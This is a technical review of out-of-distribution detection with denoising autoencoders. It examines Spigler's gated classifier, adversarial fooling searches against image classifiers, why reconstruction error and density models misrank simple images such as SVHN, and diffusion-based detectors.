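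In the reported results, the gated system did slightly worse, despite the claim in the paper's discussion that it "significantly outperforms the other models" even under this attack. If each classifier again faced 200 attempts, the gated system was fooled twice and the comparison classifier never, a difference that could easily be chance.

The search's zero success rate against COOL is hard to interpret. The logarithm of COOL's final score is a constant plus the sum of the logarithms of the class's ten outputs. COOL's standard training loss uses the same sum, divided by ten. If the earlier search used that loss, both searches should push the generator in the same direction, yet the earlier one succeeded in 4.5% of trials at this threshold. A numerical fault could explain the difference. Ten outputs of 0.00001 multiply to 10⁻⁵⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and a search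 that starts from zero gets no usable gradient. Spigler's paper doesn't give enough detail to check this, so the result shouldn't count as strong evidence for COOL.

The attack on the gate was also fairly weak. With α = 3, the setting for the 99% threshold, the reconstruction error's weight in the loss is only 3/784, or about 0.004. The search therefore mainly raises the softmax probability at first, and focuses on reducing the error only once that probability is close to 1. Successful attempts took, on average, more than half of the 10,000 updates allowed, so a longer search might well succeed more often. Spigler reports no attack on the gated output with the higher learning rate, which had cut the number of updates needed to fool the plain network from 63.5 to under three.

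An experiment by Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, suggests that a stronger attack would find more fooling images. They trained a denoising autoencoder only on 8s, then started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to lower the reconstruction error. The resulting images looked much less like 8s than those from an autoencoder trained to resist adversarial changes. A denoising autoencoder's error can therefore have low points at images that aren't digits, and a search that lowers the error can reach them. Salehi and colleagues don't say whether the error there was low enough to open a gate like Spigler's.

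However, after adding a heavy penalty on large weights, Spigler found that the search passed the 99% threshold in every trial but produced images that closely resembled real digits. A good detector should behave this way, because only images of digits should pass the threshold. But the resemblance was Spigler's own judgement, and the penalty cut the thresholded accuracy to 87.84%.

### What α does at each threshold

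Spigler used α = 20 for the tests at 90% and α = 3 for those at 99%. The choice matters because α and the threshold together determine the largest reconstruction error that the classifier will accept.

If the softmax is completely certain and the curvature penalty isn't active, the output equals exp(−α × error/784). It exceeds a threshold t only if

error < −784 × log(t) / α

At t = 0.9 and α = 20, the limit is 4.1, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.15 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the limits for each combination.

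| | α = 20 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 90% | 4.1 | 27.5 |
| Threshold 99% | 0.4 | 2.6 |

With α = 3, the gate would do almost nothing at the 90% threshold, since two images can't be more than 28 apart. With α = 20, a digit would need an almost perfect reconstruction to pass the 99% threshold, and the classifier would probably reject most genuine digits. Neither setting works at both thresholds, so the gated row in the main table covers two classifiers with different settings.

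Every detector needs a cut-off, but the gated output isn't a general-purpose confidence that a user can threshold anywhere, as the softmax output appears to be. The comparison with COOL is also uneven, because Spigler adjusted α for each threshold but kept COOL's ω at 10. Spigler notes that a higher ω might have improved COOL's results. COOL's low accuracy at the 99% threshold is partly due to the tenth power in its score. Adjusting the softness parameter could have corrected this, but would also have made COOL easier to fool.

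At these limits, the gate also rejects noisy digits. Training noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a typical length of 0.2 × √784 = 5.6. If a digit has that much noise and the autoencoder removes all of it, the reconstruction error is about 5.6, which is over the limit at both thresholds. The gate therefore treats the digit as foreign, even though the autoencoder has learned to handle this kind of input and a person could probably read it.

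### Did the gate reject unfamiliar digits?

Spigler also tested the gate on collected images, which are better evidence about accidental overgeneralisation than fooling inputs are. In the open-set test on MNIST, Spigler trained each classifier on between one and ten of the digits and tested it on all ten, with a fixed threshold of 99%. Spigler repeated this ten times for each number of known digits below ten, choosing the digits at random each time.

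Spigler compared the classifiers by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted images that the classifier labels correctly, and recall is the share of known digits that it accepts and labels correctly. A classifier trained on only one digit that accepts every image has a recall of 1 but a precision of about 0.1, which gives an F-measure of 0.18. Spigler reports that the gated classifier outperformed both the plain network and COOL. As in the fooling test, though, the result depends on where each method's scores fall relative to a fixed threshold.

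The one-class test doesn't have this problem because it uses AUROC, which depends only on ranking, and α doesn't affect the ranking unless the curvature penalty is active. Spigler trained each model on a single digit, tested it on all ten, and averaged the results over the ten choices of training digit. The gated model reached 0.964. A one-class SVM, an older method that fits a boundary around a single class, reached 0.952, and COOL reached 0.753. With one class and no negative examples, the softmax contributes almost nothing, so this is essentially a test of the gate alone.

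The comparison with COOL is unfair. When every training image belongs to one class, a COOL network can reach its training targets by ignoring the input and always outputting 0.1 for each of that class's units. Kardan and Stanley prevent this in their own one-class networks by including at least one negative example, such as an image of random pixels, but Spigler included none. Spigler also changed the autoencoder's settings from the main fooling test, using more noise and the heavy weight penalty.

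The closest thing to an independent replication supports the gate's score but not its lead over the SVM. Salehi and colleagues ran the same one-digit test with a denoising autoencoder that had no classifier and no curvature penalty, scoring each image by its reconstruction error. Its average AUROC was 0.959, close to Spigler's 0.964, but the one-class SVM in their comparison scored 0.960. Spigler had used fixed settings for the SVM, so the 0.012 gap in that study may be due more to those settings than to the methods.

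The task gets harder as the number of known classes grows. When Salehi and colleagues trained on two digits at a time, the denoising autoencoder's average AUROC fell to 0.928. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained on nine digits and tested on the tenth, and their denoising autoencoder averaged only 0.731. The studies used different networks and noise, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a decline makes sense because an autoencoder that can redraw nine digits can already reproduce most of the strokes in the tenth. A gate for a full digit classifier has to accept all ten digits, so the one-class score overstates how well it would reject an unfamiliar symbol.

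### Does the denoising itself help?

Spigler didn't compare the denoising autoencoder with an ordinary one, trained to copy clean images, so the results don't show how much the denoising contributed. An ordinary autoencoder with the same 400 hidden units would also have to compress 784 pixels and might reconstruct unfamiliar images just as badly. The mathematical link to the log-density gradient is a reason to expect denoising to help, but the benchmark results would look similar if any autoencoder worked. Spigler also gives no MNIST results without the curvature penalty, which may rarely have been active with 784 pixels.

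Yoon and colleagues did make the comparison, using identical architectures and scoring images by reconstruction error. The table gives AUROCs for some of their tests. ImageNet32 is ImageNet shrunk to 32×32 pixels, and CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary autoencoder | Denoising autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine MNIST digits | The tenth digit (average) | 0.677 | 0.731 |
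| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.650 | 0.671 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| ImageNet32 | SVHN | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| ImageNet32 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.915 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet32 | CelebA | 0.325 | 0.426 |

Denoising helped or made no difference in all of these tests, but it never turned a detector that did worse than chance into a useful one. The average gain on MNIST comes mostly from two digits. With 3 as the unfamiliar digit, the AUROC rose from 0.734 to 0.935, and with 4 from 0.661 to 0.884. It fell slightly for 0, 1 and 7. Yoon and colleagues report the variation between training runs only for their own method, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

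Other work suggests that the benefit depends on the kind of noise. *Graph Regularized Autoencoder and its Application in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that adding Gaussian noise did not noticeably help, but adding specially designed noise did.

The clearest evidence comes from brain scans. Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection*, trained denoising autoencoders on images of healthy tissue and looked for tumours and bleeding where the reconstruction differed from the scan. Adding independent noise to every pixel, as Spigler did, worked poorly. They got much better results from coarse noise, made by smoothly stretching a small grid of random values, such as 16×16, over the whole image. Shifting the brightness of the whole image by a single random amount also did significantly worse than coarse noise. The coarseness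 of the noise mattered more than its strength.

A likely reason is that a network can remove fine-grained noise by averaging nearby pixels, which works equally well on tumours and healthy tissue. Coarse noise creates blotches about the size of a lesion, so the network can remove them only if it has learned what a healthy brain looks like there.

Kascenas and colleagues' network also has skip connections, which carry fine detail directly from the encoder to the decoder and make it easier to copy the input. Spigler's network has no connections that bypass its 400 hidden units, so the type of noise may matter less there. Still, Spigler tested only one type, and training with coarser noise might have produced a better gate.

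### Can denoising be built into the classifier?

A simpler approach, which Vincent and colleagues originally intended, is to use denoising to find better starting weights for the classifier and then discard the decoder. The resulting network may have better features, but it still ends in an ordinary softmax, so it can't give every class a low probability at once. Training on labels afterwards may also remove details that the denoising task had preserved, because the classification loss doesn't reward keeping them. Better accuracy on known classes wouldn't show whether the network had become less confident on unknown ones.

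Noise augmentation, which adds noise to the training images but keeps their labels, has a more direct drawback. It trains the classifier to label a noisy 6 as a 6, which is useful when real inputs are noisy but enlarges the region that the classifier labels confidently. No training example shows where that region should end. A denoising autoencoder is trained on the same noisy images but learns how they differ from clean ones, and the gate uses that difference.

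Keeping the reconstruction task during training is more promising, because the features then have to describe the input as well as its class. In *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018) argue that the deeper layers of an ordinary classifier lose details that could reveal an unknown class. Their network compresses the activations at several depths into short codes and learns to rebuild the input from them. To detect unknown classes, it joins these codes to the classifier's ordinary outputs and measures how far the combined vector is from the average for each known class, rather than using the reconstruction error.

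Using codes from earlier layers could help with the feature overlap described above, because a dog and a cat that produce the same final features may still differ in those codes. Yoshihashi and colleagues report that their method beat existing deep open-set classifiers for most combinations of known and unknown data, and that adding reconstruction didn't significantly reduce accuracy on the known classes.

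Their design is related to the ladder network, an earlier model that adds noise to its hidden layers and learns to remove it. Yoshihashi and colleagues replaced the noise with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, because this made the classifier slightly more accurate on known classes. Dropout is also a kind of corruption, so this isn't a clean test of training without noise. Still, a successful open-set method used reconstruction without the Gaussian noise that Spigler's theory depends on.

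### Rejecting a strange input or repairing it

A system can also use the denoiser to repair an input, passing the cleaned-up version to the classifier instead of measuring how far the autoencoder moves the input. A gate rejects the noisy digit from the earlier calculation because the reconstruction is 5.6 away from the input, but a repair system would remove the noise and classify a clean digit.

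Repair can also be applied to a network's hidden activations. In *State-Reification Networks* (2019), Lamb and colleagues modelled the distribution of hidden activations that training data produce. At test time, their method moves new activations towards that distribution, so that later layers receive the kind of input they were trained on. They report better generalisation, especially with few labelled examples, and better results from adversarial training.

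In those problems, the input has a correct label among the known classes, but a disturbance hides it. An input from an unknown class has no such label, and moving it towards the training data only makes it look as if it had one. In the two-point example from the previous section, the ideal denoiser moves an input of 10 to almost exactly 1. The gate for that input is about 10⁻⁷⁸, so a gated classifier gives it no label. A classifier that received only the denoiser's output would treat it as an ordinary example of the data at +1.

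An autoencoder that is better at exposing unfamiliar inputs can be more dangerous when used to repair them. Salehi and colleagues gave an image of a 1 to two autoencoders trained only on 8s. The ordinary denoising autoencoder reproduced the 1 perfectly, so its reconstruction error did not reveal that the digit was unfamiliar. Their adversarially trained autoencoder turned the 1 into an 8. That is ideal when the autoencoder is used to reject unfamiliar inputs, because the large reconstruction error exposes the 1. But if the reconstruction were passed to a classifier as a repaired input, the classifier would receive a convincing 8 and label it confidently.

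Kascenas and colleagues use a denoising autoencoder to find tumours in brain scans. The autoencoder removes the tumour, and subtracting its healthy-looking reconstruction from the original scan shows where the tumour was. A diagnostic classifier that received only the reconstruction could therefore miss the tumour.

A system could do both by classifying the repaired input but withholding the label if the repair was too large. It would still need a limit on the size of the repair, and no single limit can accept every noisy digit and reject every foreign one. The noisy digit needs a change of 5.6, while a foreign digit such as a neatly drawn 1 needs almost none if the autoencoder can reproduce it.

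Even when a denoising autoencoder repairs the inputs, the classifier still needs testing against attackers who take the autoencoder into account. Such attackers have repeatedly defeated autoencoder defences against adversarial examples.

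## When does reconstruction error miss an unfamiliar input?

Spigler's gate can reject an input only if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly. But an autoencoder can also overgeneralise and accurately reconstruct inputs that are nothing like its training data. Some of these failures come from how real networks behave outside the region they learned. Others would happen even with a perfect denoiser, because reconstruction error depends partly on how simple an input is.

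### Perfect copies, arbitrarily far away

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, begin with a linear autoencoder, which has no ReLUs or other non-linear units. Its encoder multiplies an input by a matrix to get a shorter list of d numbers, and its decoder multiplies that list by another matrix to get back to the original size. Minimising the squared error on centred data makes the autoencoder keep the d directions in which the data vary most and drop the rest. If the columns of V are those directions, at right angles and each of length 1, the reconstruction of an input x (written as a row) is

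r(x) = x V Vᵀ

Now take any point a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of d numbers. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix,

r(a) = c Vᵀ V Vᵀ = c Vᵀ = a

The reconstruction is perfect however large c is. Moving outwards from the edge of the data along a kept direction therefore reaches points arbitrarily far from every training example, still with zero error.

Suppose the training points lie on a diagonal line between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the autoencoder has one hidden unit. It reconstructs (1, −1) as (0, 0), an error of 1.41, but it reconstructs (1000, 1000) perfectly.

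A ReLU autoencoder can have this problem too, because it can become linear beyond the edge of the data. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. Well outside the data, they found a region where the error was lower than in much of the area that the training points occupied. With two clusters of points, the error was also low in a region between the clusters.

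Sigmoid units level off, which prevented the outward failure in these experiments. But with two clusters, the sigmoid autoencoder's error in a strip between them was still lower than on many training points.

### Images that beat every real digit

Bouman and Heskes then trained convolutional autoencoders on a few MNIST digits at a time. Each autoencoder compressed an image to two numbers, so the researchers could look for failures by decoding a grid of number pairs into images. They passed each image through the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error.

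| Training digits | Constructed image | Its error | Lowest error on a real training digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | Shares strokes with the digits but resembles none of them | 0.014 | 8.47 |
| 0 and 1 | A mixture of 0 and 1 | 0.022 | 1.61 |

The paper defines these errors as averages over the pixels, but they are presumably totals, because an average can't exceed 1 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. In both tests, any threshold that accepts even one training digit would also accept the constructed image.

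Compressing each image to two numbers makes the contrast larger. Two numbers can't capture the slant, thickness and shape of a handwritten digit, so even the best-reconstructed digit has a substantial error. The decoder produced the constructed image from two numbers, so the encoder only has to recover those numbers to reproduce it. Spigler's autoencoder, with 400 hidden units, should reconstruct real digits much better, which would narrow the gap. But it can also produce many more images, and they may not all be digits.

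Some of the unexpected regions of low error were harmless. One, at the edge of the 1s, corresponded to a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, which a user would want the detector to accept.

The failures also depended on the random seed and on the choice of digits. Sometimes a region of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. A detector can do well in tests and still have such a region. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for images in these regions before relying on an autoencoder, using gradient-based optimisation if it has too many hidden numbers to search with a grid.

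These images came from a deliberate search, but unfamiliar inputs can also get low errors by accident, as the 1 did in Salehi and colleagues' denoising autoencoder for 8s. The problem isn't specific to images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detecting unusual conditions while an AI agent controls a simulated lander, lists low errors on unfamiliar inputs as the main limitation of autoencoder detectors.

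### How much of this does denoising fix?

Bouman and Heskes tested ordinary autoencoders. Training with noise does change the linear case. For Gaussian data centred on zero, Javid and colleagues give a formula for the best denoiser. Along a direction in which the data have variance v, with noise of standard deviation s, it becomes

r(x) = x · v / (v + s²)

The error is therefore x · s² / (v + s²), which grows with distance from the centre instead of staying at zero, but it may grow very slowly. With v = 1 and s = 0.2, a point ten standard deviations from the centre has an error of only 0.38. A point just 0.38 from the centre has the same error in a direction where the data don't vary at all (v = 0). Denoising removes the perfect copies, but the error grows 26 times more slowly where v = 1 than where v = 0.

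In a non-linear network, training on noisy examples helps close to the data but doesn't control how the network extrapolates farther out. Bouman and Heskes doubt that this kind of training produces a reliable detector. They are discussing Salehi and colleagues' adversarially trained autoencoder, which they compare to a denoising one. They argue, without testing it, that strange inputs can still have internal codes close to those of normal data.

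Extrapolation also poorly explains one result from the previous section. With or without denoising, Yoon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 autoencoders usually gave SVHN house numbers lower reconstruction errors than familiar photographs. Scattered faults in a network would be unlikely to produce such a consistent reversal.

### An ideal denoiser can prefer the gap

Take the two-point data again, with half the probability at +1 and half at −1, but raise the noise from s = 0.5 to s = 2. The ideal denoiser is now

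r(x) = tanh(x / s²) = tanh(x / 4)

At x = 1 the denoiser returns 0.245, so real data have a reconstruction error of 0.755. At the midpoint, where there are no data, it returns 0, so the error is zero. With this much noise, an input near 1 could almost as easily have come from −1, so the denoiser moves inputs towards the middle.

At low noise, the curvature penalty closed the gate at the midpoint, as it should. But when s = 2, the denoiser's slope there is only 0.25, so the slope minus 1 is negative (−0.75) and there is no penalty. With α = 20, as before, the gate is then fully open at the midpoint and almost closed (about 0.0000003) on the real data, which is the opposite of what it should do.

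The denoiser is working correctly here. The blurred density has its only peak at 0, and the gate finds that peak.

### Why simple inputs get low errors

Javid and colleagues explain more generally when unfamiliar inputs get lower errors than familiar ones. To compute the error, they add fresh noise to the test input, denoise the result, and measure its squared distance from the original input, averaged over the noise. This differs slightly from Spigler's error, which is computed by giving the denoiser the test input without added noise.

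Call the ideal denoiser for the familiar data D_p. To analyse its errors on OOD inputs, imagine a second ideal denoiser, D_q, for the OOD data. For an OOD input x with noisy version y, the error splits into two parts:

x − D_p(y) = (x − D_q(y)) + (D_q(y) − D_p(y))

Now square this and average. D_q(y) is the mean of the OOD inputs that could have produced y, so the first part averages to zero for every y and the cross term disappears. Subtracting the average error on familiar inputs gives

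OOD error − familiar error = (H_q − H_p) + M

H_q is the average error of D_q on OOD inputs, and H_p is the average error of D_p on familiar inputs. Their difference compares how hard the two kinds of input are to denoise when each has its own ideal denoiser. M is the average squared distance between the two denoisers' outputs on noisy OOD inputs. M equals s⁴ times the average squared difference between the two log-density gradients, by the identity that links a denoiser to its gradient.

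M is never negative, so using the wrong denoiser can only increase the error on OOD inputs. But H_q − H_p can be negative, and if the OOD inputs are easier to denoise than the familiar ones by more than M, they get lower errors and the detector ranks the two groups the wrong way round.

At the midpoint of the two-point example, D_q always outputs 0, which is the correct answer, so H_q = 0. For s = 2, H_p is 0.796 and M is 0.174, so the gap is −0.622. For s = 0.5, H_p is 0.07 and M is 0.64, so the gap is positive. At that noise level, adding fresh noise solves the midpoint problem without any curvature penalty, because the noise moves the input off its balance point and the denoiser then moves it to one side or the other.

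The same thing happens without any gap in the data. Suppose the familiar data are Gaussian with variance 1, the OOD data are Gaussian with the same centre and variance 0.25, and s = 1. Then H_p = 0.5, H_q = 0.2 and M = 0.1125, so the average error is 0.1875 lower on the OOD data than on the familiar data. Javid and colleagues show that, in this Gaussian setting, OOD data with the same centre and less variance always get a lower average error at any noise level.

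When the noise is very strong, the ideal denoiser returns the average training image for every input, so the reconstruction error is the squared distance between the input and that average. Low-contrast images that resemble the average therefore get low errors, whatever they show.

To check whether this accounts for the reversal on real images, Javid and colleagues used trained denoisers to estimate the terms for the two most strongly reversed pairs in their benchmark. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were the familiar data, and SVHN was the OOD data in both pairs. The SVHN house numbers were easier to denoise, and the mismatch term offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage. The estimated terms added up to within 8.3% of the observed gap, even though real networks only approximate ideal denoisers. This is good evidence for the explanation, but only for the two pairs where it was most expected to apply.

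Familiar inputs also vary in how hard they are to reconstruct. In *ARES*, Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder on all ten MNIST digits and found much lower errors for 1s than for most other digits. An error of 0.06 would be high for a 1 but low for a 2 or an 8. A single threshold that accepts most 2s therefore also accepts badly reconstructed inputs that look like 1s. They subtract from each input's error the typical error of the training examples with the most similar internal codes, and report that this improves detection. The subtraction corrects for difficulty only if the OOD input's code is near those of familiar inputs that are about as hard to reconstruct.

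Spigler's results on Fashion-MNIST suggest that a strict threshold can greatly reduce accuracy when the familiar data are difficult. Requiring 90% confidence cut the gated classifier's accuracy from 91.59% to 77.8%, but the plain network's only from 91.65% to 90.91%. Clothing has more texture than handwritten digits, so larger reconstruction errors probably made the gate reject many genuine items. At that threshold, the search never fooled the gated classifier or COOL, but COOL was more accurate, at 87%.

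### Two parallel sheets

Javid and colleagues also prove a theorem that extends the two-point example to many dimensions. Half of the familiar data lie on each of two parallel flat sheets, a distance ω apart, and the OOD data lie on a third sheet halfway between them. The data have the same Gaussian spread on every sheet, so the familiar and OOD data differ only in their position perpendicular to the sheets, and the errors along the sheets cancel.

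The result depends on ζ = ω/s, the distance between the two familiar sheets measured in standard deviations of noise. The OOD data have a lower average reconstruction error than the familiar data when ζ is small enough, and a higher one when ζ is large enough. The theorem doesn't give numerical limits, but evaluating its formula shows that the order reverses at about ζ = 2.1. In the two-point example, ω = 2, so ζ is 1 when s = 2 and 4 when s = 0.5.

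This problem probably isn't the main weakness of Spigler's gate on MNIST. With training noise of 0.2, it would require sheets less than about 0.42 apart, and images of different digits usually differ by much more than that. The problem matters more for detectors that use heavy noise.

According to the other half of the theorem, the denoiser's uncertainty about the clean input is higher on average for the OOD data at every noise level, even when the reconstruction error is misleading. This uncertainty is measured by the total variance of the clean input given the noisy input. A noisy input in the middle could have come from either sheet, so the choice between them is most uncertain there. In the two-point example with s = 2, the average variance is 0.826 for the midpoint and 0.796 for real data. With s = 0.5, the averages are 0.365 and 0.069, respectively.

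This variance is s² times the denoiser's slope, the quantity behind Spigler's curvature penalty. At s = 2 the slope is still higher at the midpoint (0.25) than at the real data (0.235), but both values are far below the penalty's fixed cut-off of 1. Comparing the slope with its usual value on familiar data would still detect the difference, although it is small. The difference would be harder to see in real images because the denoiser's uncertainty varies from image to image, whereas the theorem assumes the same uncertainty along the sheets for every input.

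### Would the density itself work better?

Spigler considered the training data's probability density the ideal basis for a confidence score, but used a denoiser because the density is hard to compute. In the two-point example, the clean data have zero density at the midpoint, so an accurate density model seems like the obvious solution.

A normalising flow is one kind of model that can calculate a density. It is an invertible network that converts an image into a list with as many numbers as the image has pixel values. Training makes these lists follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The density of an image is the density of its list multiplied by the factor by which the network stretches or shrinks the space around that image.

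Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested a flow called Glow in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They reported densities in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so lower figures mean higher density.

| Training data | New images from the same source | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
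| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

In both cases the model gave the unfamiliar images a higher density than images like those it was trained on. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

The effect also appeared in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, a density model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. Averaging five flows didn't help, and the problem was present throughout training, so stopping early wouldn't have avoided it. It wasn't symmetric, since a flow trained on SVHN didn't give CIFAR-10 images higher densities than SVHN images. Images of a single colour had the highest densities, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) gives an AUROC below 10% for a CIFAR-10 flow tested on SVHN.

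### Why density models rate simple images so highly

Nalisnick and colleagues explain SVHN's higher density by saying that it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average images, but SVHN varies less around its average. If the log-density curves downwards away from the average, images closer to the average get higher densities. For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, an approximate calculation predicts that SVHN will score higher whatever the network's weights are. The researchers tested the explanation by reducing the contrast of the images, which raised their density.

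This closely parallels the Gaussian denoising example. Summed over all pixel values, the variance is 155.9 for SVHN and 189.2 for CIFAR-10. Under very strong noise, an ideal CIFAR-10 denoiser would therefore also reconstruct SVHN images better than CIFAR-10 images on average, as long as the squared distance between the two datasets' average images is less than about 33.

Nalisnick and colleagues later considered another explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be somewhere samples almost never fall. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at the origin, but nearly all its samples lie about 55 units away, because there is so much more space at that distance. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. A detector can look for images outside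 it by flagging unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones.

This test helps with some datasets and fails with others. When Glow was trained on CelebA faces, the densities of CIFAR images were closer to the expected value than those of new faces, so the test couldn't reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the faces.

Researchers disagree about whether the models are at fault. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a generalised typicality test worked well in the settings where density had failed, and argued that the failures alone don't prove that a model is badly calibrated. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, challenged the typical-set explanation and attributed the failures to models that estimate the density wrongly.

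Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, offer an explanation compatible with both observations. Their example is a three-dimensional model density made of a sheet and a distant, equally thin thread. Suppose the thread has one millionth of the total probability, and its thickness is one ten-millionth of its length. Its central density is then about ten times that of the sheet, because its probability is concentrated in a tiny volume. But only about one in a million samples from the model would land on the thread.

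This would explain why density models never generate the unfamiliar images to which they assign such high density, and why the problem affects simple images, which vary in fewer directions and so occupy less volume. Giving complicated images a high density would take a lot of probability, and the model would then generate them. The density in such a small region can be badly wrong, as Zhang and colleagues suspect, without making the model less accurate elsewhere. Kamkari and colleagues used this idea to build a detector that accepts an image only if its density is high and the model's density extends in enough directions around it. It matched or beat the best existing detectors built on the same models.

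Volume alone doesn't explain why a model would place a thin region of high density around images of house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues point to earlier findings that flows concentrate on fine local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels, which simple unfamiliar images share with the training data. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes the same view, that features common to many datasets dominate the density and the content of the picture has little effect on it.

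### Even a perfect density answers a different question

*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues that better models wouldn't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe an input. Suppose a measurement has a density of 0.4 at A and 0.1 at B. Changing to a scale that stretches only the region around A tenfold reduces the density there to 0.04. B now has the higher density, although neither input has changed.

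Li and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between what the score measures and how likely an input is to be OOD. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), where p(x) is the density of the familiar data and supplies only the denominator. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

In their example, familiar data are Gaussian around 0 and OOD data are Gaussian around 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags inputs far from 0 in either direction, for an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging only large positive values raises the AUROC to 0.921, because the OOD data lie on that side. A density model centred far to the left of 0 would produce this better ranking, even though it would fit the familiar data very poorly. Li and colleagues found that a Gaussian model of features from an ImageNet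 network detected OOD images better as they made it fit the familiar features less well.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) partly defends density by showing that ranking by it gives the best possible AUROC if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed. In that case p(x | OOD) is constant, so only p(x) affects the ranking. But house numbers are far from uniformly distributed over the space of possible images, and a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates generally isn't uniform in another.

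Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without some assumption about which out-of-distribution inputs matter. A detector based on reconstruction error assumes that unfamiliar inputs are hard to denoise, or at least not much easier to denoise than familiar ones. That assumption is false for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

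## Do diffusion models make better detectors?

Spigler's autoencoder learned to remove noise of a single strength, whereas a diffusion model learns to remove noise of every strength, from faint grain to static that completely hides the picture. The network receives a noisy image and its noise level, and is trained to minimise the same squared error as a denoising autoencoder. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A detector only needs to add a chosen level of noise to a test image and measure how the network responds.

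The link between denoising and the log-density gradient holds at each noise level, so one trained diffusion model gives the gradients of densities blurred by different amounts. Detectors built on such models have improved quickly. The newest, DUO, beats a plain classifier's confidence on five of the six dataset pairs for which both figures are available, but it loses on one of the two pairs where the unfamiliar photographs most resemble the familiar ones.

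### What the extra noise levels add

The earlier formula for Gaussian data shows how the noise levels differ. Along a direction with variance v, the ideal denoiser removes a share s²/(v + s²) of an input's deviation from the average. In photographs, the overall layout of light and dark varies much more than fine detail, so this example uses v = 1 for layout and v = 0.01 for detail. At s = 0.1, the denoiser removes 50% of the detail but only 1% of the layout, so a strange layout hardly adds to the reconstruction error. At s = 1, it removes 50% of the layout and 99% of the detail.

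With the two-point data, changing the noise level even reversed which inputs had the lower error. Anyone training an ordinary denoising autoencoder has to choose the noise level before knowing which unfamiliar inputs the network will receive.

*Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) treats the diffusion model as a denoising autoencoder with an adjustable bottleneck. Spigler's autoencoder passed every image through 400 hidden units, whereas in a diffusion model the amount of noise limits how much of the input gets through, and the user can change it after training. The method adds noise to the test image at a range of levels, reconstructs the image from each noisy version, and measures how far each reconstruction differs from the original. The detector uses all of these errors to make its decision.

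Suppose a model trained on faces receives a photograph of a house number. With light noise, most of the number survives and the model only has to remove the noise. With heavy noise, the model has to fill in most of the picture from what it learned about faces, so it is much less likely to reconstruct the number accurately.

### Dividing the gradient by the curvature

Spigler's gate multiplies two factors, one based on the size of the log-density gradient and one on the curvature. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, combine the same two quantities by division:

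T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / κ(x)

Here κ(x) is minus the sum of the second derivatives of log p over all coordinates, so it is positive near a peak. The reason for dividing is that the two quantities have the same average over the data. In one dimension,

(log p)″ = p″/p − (p′/p)²

Averaging this over the data means multiplying by p and integrating. The first term becomes the integral of p″, which is zero because p′ goes to zero at both ends. The average squared gradient therefore equals the average of the curvature, −(log p)″. With many coordinates, both quantities usually stay close to their averages for familiar inputs, so T is close to 1.

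For a Gaussian with d coordinates of variance σ², the ratio is T = ‖x‖²/(dσ²). Nearly all samples have T close to 1, but the centre has T = 0 even though the density is highest there. T helps in a case where reconstruction error failed, with OOD data that have the same centre as the familiar data but a variance of 0.25 instead of 1. At a noise level of s = 1, T averages 1 for the familiar data and 0.625 for the OOD data. With 3,072 coordinates, T has a standard deviation of only about 0.026 on familiar inputs, so a value of 0.625 is easy to distinguish.

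The improvement comes from treating unusually low values as suspicious too. Spigler's gate can't do that, because it treats a reconstruction error of zero as perfect. The curvature doesn't contribute to the improvement, since it is constant for a Gaussian.

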